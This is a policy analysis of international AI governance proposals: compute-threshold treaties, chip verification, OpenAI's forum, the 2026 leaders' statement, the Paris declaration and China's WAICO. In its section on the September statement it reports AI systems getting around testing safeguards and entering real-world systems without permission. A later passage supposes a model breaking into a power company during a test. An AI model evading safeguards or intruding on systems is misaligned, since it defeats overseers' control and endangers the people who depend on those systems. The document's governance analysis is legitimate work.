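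A government with specialised laboratories could probably open a chip and alter its meter, but doing this to thousands of chips would be slow and would leave traces. Ansari therefore recommends the standard the IAEA uses for its seals, which is that tampering need not be impossible but should be detectable. A hidden flaw that a government inserted during manufacture would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run. The IT Security Agency's witnessed chip-making is meant to address that threat, but it would not cover the advanced chips.

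Remote off-switches would fix the weakness in Belfield's chip ban by letting exporters disable chips that an uncertified country already owned. Ansari rates them as technically in need of research and politically speculative. Few governments would run hospitals, banks and ministries on computers that a foreign power could turn off, and the countries most worried about this might buy less capable chips from suppliers outside the agreement.

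## Two treaty designs that limit training by computation

Inspectors can check chips and training records only if a treaty defines what they should look for. The Harnessing AI Risk proposal would ban "dangerous AI" without defining it. Two drafts from 2025 are more exact, and both base their rules on the amount of computation used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which large training runs could continue until public testers found an unacceptable risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop large runs altogether, possibly for decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.

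### How compute thresholds work

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 14 billion parameters that learns from 6 trillion tokens would therefore need

6 × 14 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

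A thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips that many proposals use as a unit of measurement, would finish the run in about six days at 10¹⁵ operations a second each.

Developers can estimate how much computation they will use to train a model before they start, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. This link is only an observed trend, so Scholefield and colleagues treat a threshold as an "initial filter" for finding models worth examining. Some researchers would add other criteria, such as the quality of the training data or the model's expected abilities, but these are harder to measure. The MIRI team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but settled for computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

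According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, an American bill would directly ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A regulator could be confident that a system met this definition only after someone had built it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) traces the first compute threshold in force to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump later revoked the order. Treaty drafts usually set lower thresholds than laws do. The lowest threshold in the table comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The table also includes a draft treaty by the researcher Tolga Bilge and a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI.

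| Law or proposal | Threshold, in operations | Would it cover the run of 5 × 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10²¹ | Yes |
| MIRI agreement, approval needed | 10²² | Yes |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ | Yes |
| MIRI agreement, ban | 10²⁴ | No |
| Licences suggested by Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | No |
| PauseAI's pause | 10²⁵ | No |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | No |
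| Biden's order, and a California bill the governor vetoed | 10²⁶ | No |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest, so agreeing to "a compute threshold" settles very little until somebody chooses the number.

PauseAI (2024) wants all UN member states to sign a treaty creating an "international AI safety agency", a name easily confused with that of the AI Safety Agency. PauseAI's agency would have to approve every deployment, and every new training run above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters. Unless developers could guarantee safety, nobody could train a general system with more than 10²⁵ operations, more than 10¹² parameters or abilities likely to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The Harnessing AI Risk proposal sets none of these numerical limits and does not require its agency to approve each run. PauseAI's plan has no separate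 security agency and no counterpart to the Lab.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The treaty began as a 2024 article in *Time* by a Dutch non-profit, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. The full version of March 2025 leaves the computation threshold to national AI safety institutes, which would set it, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They might count only a model's initial training, or also include later training and the computation the model uses to answer questions. This flexibility would help the treaty keep up with the technology, but governments would have to ratify it without knowing how many of their companies it would cover.

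The treaty would apply above the threshold to public and private developers and, ideally, to military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues also reject the exemption that several other drafts give to an international laboratory.

Every covered developer would face three audits. In the first, testers from the institutes or other public bodies would examine the model at intervals during its development. They would need more access than an ordinary user has. At the deepest level of access, they could inspect the model's parameters and retrain it to see what it could do. The institutes could also demand a safety case.

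An information security audit would check how well the company protects its model, code and data from theft. A governance audit would cover risk assessments, emergency plans and "safety culture", a nuclear industry term for whether an organisation really puts safety first. IAEA teams assess safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff.

Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. Scholefield and colleagues argue that such audits are already routine in other high-risk industries and are less likely to expose sensitive information. The second claim is doubtful for security audits, since a list of the weak points in a laboratory's defences would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

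If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make sure development paused. But the treaty also requires the institutes to be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable. With today's tests, they will often be neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous. The treaty does not specify whether development should continue in that case, probably the most common one.

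It also sets no penalty for failing the security or governance audit. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that authorities could weigh all three kinds of evidence together when deciding whether a model may go ahead. They could then pause a model because of poor security, even if it would have been acceptable in a well-guarded laboratory. This puts safety and security under one system of oversight led by the institutes, whereas the Harnessing AI Risk proposal divides them between two agencies.

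Most of the institutes lack the powers they would need. The American and British ones cannot even demand access to a model. The paper's summary gives the institutes' international network "authority to pause development", but its detailed provisions leave enforcement to each government. The treaty also depends on China, which is outside the network. In 2024 researchers identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. Because an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, the United States and China would have to accept each other's test results.

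### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. The agreement therefore tries to stop progress well before that point. Its limits on training are:

- **Below 10²² operations**, developers need no approval.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴**, they need approval, and inspectors may monitor the run.
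- **Above 10²⁴**, training is illegal unless the international body makes an exception, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.
- **Further training of an existing model** is illegal above 10²³.

The ban would have covered many models that already existed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends low limits by arguing that nobody knows how much computation produces dangerous capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version of the agreement under the same title in July, and it keeps both main limits.

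The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would need to prove only how much computation the developer used, not the developer's intent.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. Both would have to consent to every major decision. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would track chips, review training runs and define forbidden research. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a limit for 30 days without waiting for the Council.

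The institute's earlier draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, was very different. It had a central International Superintelligence Agency and a 15-member council that decided most matters by majority. The later draft relies much more on American and Chinese intelligence services to check compliance. It is more realistic about who holds power, but other members would have little say, since its Council could amend the agreement without their consent.

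Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor how the chips were used and could have them switched off if the use couldn't be verified. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and sales to non-members would normally be forbidden.

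The technical body would classify some research as "controlled", which governments would monitor, and some as "banned". The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods of spreading training across unmonitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

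Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection. The accused country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, who could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The earlier draft required only a majority, and under the chemical weapons treaty the accused government has no right to refuse.

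Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes. The draft justifies strikes as self-defence. Members could agree among themselves not to retaliate, but a country outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise. It could reply that the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and that training a model is not an armed attack.

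The team does not expect governments to accept all this at once, and describes one possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
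4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it under common controls.

The gradual approach conflicts with the team's own warning that verification gets harder with every year of progress. Arms control agreements have often taken years to negotiate, and by the time anyone reached the fourth stage, its limits might need to be much lower.

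### One run under both treaties

Suppose a Canadian company plans the training run of 5 × 10²³ operations described above. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would cover the run only if the institutes chose a low threshold, so assume they adopted Bilge's figure of 10²³ operations.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Gives public testers access during development, passes security and governance audits, and presents a safety case if asked | Uses chips in a declared facility, submits its code, data and computation estimate before starting, and uses only approved methods |
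| Canadian authorities | Test the model, collect usage reports from cloud providers, and enforce a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Report the run in advance, register the chips and stop any run that breaks the limits |
| International level | The institutes set the threshold and accept each other's results; an international body might inspect data centres | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing; the technical body can monitor, pause and test the model |

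The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave the decision mainly to Canada. Under the MIRI agreement, an American or Chinese inspector could stop the run even if Canada and every other member thought it was safe. The earlier draft treated 30 days of silence as approval, although the agency could extend the period. The later draft removed that rule, so a government could delay a foreign competitor by not responding.

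If the company increased the run tenfold to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require the same audits, but the MIRI agreement would ban the run. The MIRI agreement would also ban the original run of 5 × 10²³ operations if the company used it to improve an existing open model, because the agreement limits further training to 10²³ operations.

### Algorithms, secrets and costs

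Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years:

3⁴·² ≈ 100

A training run of 10²² operations, just small enough to need no approval, could then produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ when the agreement began. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could finish the run in about a week.

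The technical body could lower the limits at the same pace, but the largest permitted cluster would shrink from 16 chips to about five after a year, two after two years and less than one chip after three. Governments would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which the MIRI team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

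This is the team's main reason for restricting research, which it admits is "normally a bad idea". The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies instead on revising the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators revise it as often as every couple of months. That would keep the threshold current, but it would also bring more and more developers under audit, and the institutes would eventually run out of testers.

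Some safety researchers object that a research ban would also slow work on making AI safe, because that work benefits from studying capable models and using them as assistants. The MIRI team replies that early human-level systems might be unable to solve the hard problems, or might not be trustworthy enough to try, and calls relying on them "an irresponsible gamble".

Existing models may now be able to do the banned research themselves. The draft lets companies keep running them because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence development. By November 2026, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. Inspectors would therefore have to check what existing models were doing, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. The team acknowledged that this would be much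 more invasive and might become impossible.

Both treaties would expose some of the industry's most valuable secrets to outsiders. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty limits this risk by leaving the most in-depth tests to public bodies, usually in the developer's own country. The MIRI agreement lets foreign inspectors review training code and data, but only under supervision and with a record of what they open. They may not take away data or storage devices. For a challenge inspection, both the accused country and the country that requested it must approve the inspectors. Military and other sensitive data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

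These rules protect secrets better from individual inspectors than from governments. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. In the earlier draft, the agency kept information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The new rule helps the two governments verify compliance independently, but a Canadian company would have to assume that both could learn the contents of its application.

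The ban on new methods makes this less damaging than it would be today, because an approved run could use only techniques already on a common list. The training data, the locations of chips and the intelligence that members shared would still be worth stealing.

The MIRI team accepts that its agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and hurting financial markets, but does not estimate how large these losses would be. Investors have valued AI companies largely on what their future models might do, and under the agreement those companies could sell little beyond their existing models. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

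The team replies that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. But even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify very large sacrifices if the agreement removed most of the risk. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the agreement would do so, given the veto on inspections and the difficulty of finding small clusters.

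The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would disrupt AI development much less because it would let work continue until testers found a problem, but it depends on their finding it in time. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's admission that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The MIRI team adds that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control every copy of it as well as future training.

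### One agency or two

Neither treaty has a separate security agency. The MIRI agreement assigns chip tracking, research controls and model tests to divisions of one technical body, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty puts all three of its audits under the institutes.

The best reason for a single agency is that evidence about safety and evidence about security often need to be judged together. Suppose a laboratory has a 2% chance each year of having a model stolen. That might be tolerable for a translation model, but not for one that could help a terrorist make a virus. A single agency could demand stronger protection for the second model. Two agencies could each approve it by mistake, one because the model would be safe if the laboratory were secure, and the other because the laboratory met the usual security standard.

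A single agency would also be easier to hold responsible. If a stolen model caused a disaster, two agencies could blame each other, and they might have given the developer conflicting instructions beforehand. Nuclear regulators generally handle both safety and security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees reactor safety as well as protection against sabotage and hacking, and the IAEA has one department for nuclear safety and security.

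One argument for two agencies is independence, because a tester should not be the only judge of its own test sites. Another is that each agency would hold less information. The MIRI agreement's technical body would hold training code, chip locations and the names of whistleblowers, which would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

A stronger argument for a separate certifier is that it could protect trust in the monitoring equipment. Decisions about which models are too dangerous will be controversial, and a government that loses one may accuse the agency of bias. If the same agency also certified the equipment, that government might stop trusting the equipment too. Both sides could keep trusting a separate certifier during the dispute, much as rivals can disagree about a treaty while accepting the same satellite pictures.

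The MIRI agreement could accommodate such a certifier. It relies on inspectors in the data centres because the team expects chip owners to find ways around current remote monitoring. Once better monitoring equipment existed, the United States and China would have to agree that neither had tampered with it. A joint team of American and Chinese evaluators could check for tampering without taking on the rest of the IT Security Agency's mandate.

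On balance, one agency should decide whether a training run can go ahead, because that decision needs all the evidence. The body that certifies the agency's equipment and inspects its test sites should have its own director and budget, and should have to report security failures to the agency immediately. This arrangement would keep most of the independence of the two-agency plan without requiring two approvals for every model.

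Separating the regulator from the Lab matters more. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the commission in the 1970s, after critics argued that promotion had weakened its safety work. The Harnessing AI Risk proposal would recreate that conflict by putting the AI Safety Agency and the Lab in one organisation, even if it kept the IT Security Agency fully independent. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not create a lab, and any lab that governments set up separately would face the same audits as a private company.

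## The 2026 calls for an international body

Researchers and campaigners wrote most of the designs described so far. In 2026, OpenAI and about 20 governments also called for an international body, and China began to create one. All of them had in mind much weaker powers than the Harnessing AI Risk proposal would give its agencies, although OpenAI wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development.

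### OpenAI's proposals

On 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global AI body that included China. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he said the body could resemble the IAEA, and that one way to create it would be to link CAISI, the American testing centre, with other countries' AI safety institutes. The institutes already have a network, so this would be quick, but China does not belong to it.

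OpenAI's plans for the United States suggest how strong an institution it wanted. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, would eventually require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would probably miss some deadlines with its present budget.

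Six days later OpenAI went further. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Shortly before, Anthropic had called for an option to pause. The Decoder found OpenAI's demand somewhat awkward because the post's first goal was to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki argue that safety research needs such systems to make fast enough progress, but an automated researcher is also one of the developments most likely to make a slowdown necessary.

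Altman described the body in more detail in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse AI's capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He also wanted it to restrain the commercial pressures that lead companies to race unsafely. He modelled the proposal on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA.

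By July it was less clear that China would be a member. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presented the forum as part of a "democratic vision for AI" and wanted American federal law to be its foundation. China could hardly join a body described in those terms, and a forum without China could not coordinate a worldwide slowdown.

Access to American models would be the main reward for joining, much as access to chips is in Belfield's plan. It would appeal to countries that have no frontier developer, but much less to China, which has strong models of its own. It would also lose value as open models improved, because anyone can download those. The United States showed that it could withhold access in June, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the company briefly had to take both models offline.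 French President Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the move "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity. Members of the forum would therefore want a guarantee that the United States could not cut them off while they followed the rules.

### What it would take to slow development

The organisation in OpenAI's June plan would help others act together, but Altman and Pachocki do not give it the power to order a company to stop. Even a voluntary slowdown would need an agreed trigger, a way to measure whether a model had reached it, a rule for making the decision, and a way to check that large training runs had stopped.

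OpenAI has begun to address what should trigger a slowdown or halt in AI development and what to measure. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for common measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and for shared "safety bars" to determine when development should slow or stop. In its June blueprint, OpenAI also hoped that the institutes' network could develop methods for checking whether governments were applying agreed safeguards.

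The decision rule is harder, especially for a body led by one of the competitors. A slowdown tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. If the United States could start one, China would suspect it of acting just before Chinese laboratories caught up. If a majority of members could, American companies would suspect their rivals of using the vote to hold them back. The MIRI agreement addresses both suspicions by requiring American and Chinese consent, but either government can then block a slowdown that everyone else considers urgent.

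### The September statement

On 21 September a group of leaders issued a joint statement, which the Finnish presidency published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders referred to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission.

The Finnish version lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. Another country may have signed by then, since the statement remains open, or someone may have counted Finland twice,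 because both its president and prime minister signed.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The United States and China produce most frontier models, and the United Kingdom's institute is one of the most experienced at testing them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

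The statement binds its signatories to very little. They write that "we must address these risks", but they only "welcome" existing initiatives and "call for" three kinds of action.

First, the leaders call for companies "to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing". Only a law can make testing mandatory, and none of the leaders promises to pass one. Among the signatories, the European Union comes closest to having such a law, but its AI Act does not require official approval before release.

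Second, they call on governments and regional organisations "to further develop and coordinate common standards", share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. This is more practical, since the signatories could start without anyone else. But they set no deadline or budget, and most of them were already developing such standards.

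Finally, UN member states should "explore creating an international institution", which would commit them only to discussion. The institution would be able to set standards, "enable verification", and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors to data centres, or just publishing methods for national regulators to use. If a company trained a model that crossed a threshold, the institution could call a meeting of governments to discuss it, but the company could continue its work in the meantime.

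### The Paris declaration

France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, together with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) uses stronger verbs than the September statement. Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, a stage that the AI Act and China's rules mostly leave out. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare tests from different institutes.

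Other promises have large exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already limits its evaluators' access could argue that it is complying. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The complaint is fair, because the declaration has no penalties and creates no body to check compliance. It is even more cautious about international institutions than the September statement was. The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

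### Robinson and Üzümcü

Four days before the leaders' statement, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* in *Time*. Robinson is a former president of Ireland and a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. Üzümcü is a Turkish diplomat who ran the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, from 2010 to 2018. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

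Robinson had supported an international AI safety body for years. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, written after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, she repeated a call The Elders had first made in May 2023. She welcomed the cooperation in Seoul but pointed out that the commitments were still voluntary. Those in the Paris declaration two years later were also voluntary.

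The international bodies that these calls use as precedents have very different powers. Countries must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the WHO can only recommend what they should do next. An AI body modelled on the WHO would mostly advise, although compulsory incident reporting would still be an advance on most countries' present rules. A body modelled on the IAEA would need access to data centres, which is much harder for governments to accept.

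Üzümcü led the OPCW during its work in Syria, which supports both sides of the argument about inspection. Governments that disagreed about almost everything else in the war supplied ships, money and expertise to remove the chemical weapons Syria had declared, but the inspectors could not make Syria declare the rest.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than any of these groups towards setting up an organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters there. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to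 The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). In November, China became the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) has analysed the agreement article by article. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build expertise, coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. It has no stated power to test models, inspect data centres or punish a member. Magliveras suggests that it could still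 issue binding principles and guidelines. But the agreement uses the verbs "align", "coordinate" and "promote", so a member would have a good argument that it never agreed to be bound by them.

WAICO has only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, the smallest valid meeting and the smallest majority in it would be

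⅔ × 38 = 25.3, so 26 members must attend

⅔ × 26 = 17.3, so 18 must vote in favour

Fewer than half the members could therefore make a decision for all of them, and abstentions would lower the number further.

The agreement takes effect after just three ratifications. Magliveras warns that in a three-member organisation two members could hold a meeting and one vote could carry a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, because one vote out of two is not a two-thirds majority. But his general concern is reasonable, because China and one partner could set the organisation's early rules before most of the founders had ratified.

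Members will pay annual contributions, and WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Membership is therefore a small and reversible commitment, unlike in the Harnessing AI Risk proposal, which would make leaving very disadvantageous.

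WAICO is mixed evidence for the Trustless Computing Association's approach. It confirms that dozens of smaller states will join a new AI organisation and that offering technology is a good way to attract them, as the association hoped to do with its Lab. But they joined an organisation that a superpower had designed and would host, which the association's rule about admitting the United States and China together was supposed to prevent.

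### The US-China dialogue

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials said they would explore a new channel for regular talks with China about AI. After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

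Governments can use a dialogue of this kind to exchange information and prepare an agreement, but not to set rules or inspect laboratories. The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But they would have to believe the explanation, and the channel gives them no right to examine the developer's records.

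The channel resembles the secure lines in the second stage of the MIRI team's plan. It also bears on the case for the IT Security Agency, which rests on the assumption that rivals need a neutral certifier before they can communicate securely. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had no such certifier. Each government made the key tapes for encrypting its own messages and delivered them to the other through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive methods. Two governments can arrange this for a single line, but it would be much harder to extend to hundreds of ministries or to the monitoring equipment inside a data centre.

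### Where the new bodies stand on the scale of power

| Body | Membership | Main tasks | Grade of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's US-led forum | Governments, experts and others | Set standards, analyse risks, share technology | Standard-setting, with some certification |
| Institution in the September statement | UN member states | Set standards, enable verification, call meetings | Standard-setting, possibly certification |
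| WAICO | Any state the Council admits | Coordinate rules and standards, build expertise | Advice and some standard-setting |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Discuss risks, exchange news of incidents | Advice at most |

OpenAI's forum would come closest to certifying countries, because someone would have to decide which countries "follow the rules" before they received the technology. To enforce its ban directly, the AI Safety Agency would have to license firms or order them to stop, which none of the bodies in the table could do. Robinson and Üzümcü's comparison with nuclear weapons could at most justify inspections like the IAEA's.

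None of these proposals assigns security certification to a separate body. OpenAI's blueprint would put safety and security under the same institution, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does. CAISI would certify private assessors, who would examine a developer's security, its internal monitoring and its progress towards self-improving AI. The institution in the September statement could not verify much in rival countries without equipment that both sides trusted, but the leaders do not say who would certify that equipment.

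WAICO could host such a certifier, because its Council can create subsidiary bodies without a new treaty. Its members could set up a certification office in Shanghai within a few years. But Western governments would be no more likely to trust that office's certificates than China would be to trust an American office's.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the companies would write their own rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also wanted fast-changing industry practices to play a larger part, alongside government oversight. OpenAI has an additional interest in Altman's forum, which would bring it customers by distributing American AI to members.

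Altman replied that citizens and their elected representatives "must make the rules", according to the subheading of his article, reproduced in Techmeme's *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards*. Lehane added in September that industry standards should complement mandatory law, and OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had previously declined to support. This is evidence that the company will accept some binding rules. But under its blueprint, elected representatives could require a test, and the company would still decide whether to release a model that did badly. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution sensibly suggested that the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

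Many countries would also have little or no say. The G7 meeting that discussed Altman's idea included only five guest countries: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. The September statement had 20 national signatories on its first day, and WAICO has 38 founders. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are in both groups, so the two groups include at most 55 countries, leaving out about 140 of the UN's 193 members. Both remain open to others, but countries that join later would have to accept a text, and perhaps standards, that the founders had already agreed.

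American resistance is a more serious obstacle. White House officials had said before May that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and Trump's June order kept testing voluntary. Altman proposes to address this by putting the United States in charge, which might win over Washington but would make the body less acceptable to governments that saw what happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June. The dialogue with China suggests that the administration will discuss AI risks when it can do so directly with its main rival, but it has not agreed to let an outside body judge American companies.

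Technical cooperation also requires scientists to meet. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets there. American rules have also kept out some Chinese researchers with links to military institutions since 2020. Meeting elsewhere partly solves the problem. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, brought Chinese and Western scientists together in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. Such meetings are enough for discussing standards, but Chinese inspectors would have to enter the United States to examine a data centre there. An agreement on verification would need both governments to let some of their best specialists travel and to admit the other side's.

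## The United Nations and the question of a new agency

The leaders who signed the September statement asked UN members to explore an international institution for AI. Secretary-General António Guterres had already put that question to experts in October 2023, when he set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its members included James Manyika of Google, Mira Murati of OpenAI and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi. They served as individuals, and the UN invited them, in their terms of reference, to recommend what a new AI agency should do, what form it should take and when to create it.

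### Why the advisory body did not recommend an agency

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, but it did not recommend an agency. The body's members concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an organisation able to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little desire for an expensive new one.

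They also doubted the usual precedents. The IAEA deals with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and they expected AI weapons to be neither. ICAO, the aviation agency, can easily tell civilian uses from military ones, which is much harder with a general-purpose model. These differences are good reasons not to copy either agency exactly, but weaker reasons against inspecting frontier training, which needs large and expensive data centres.

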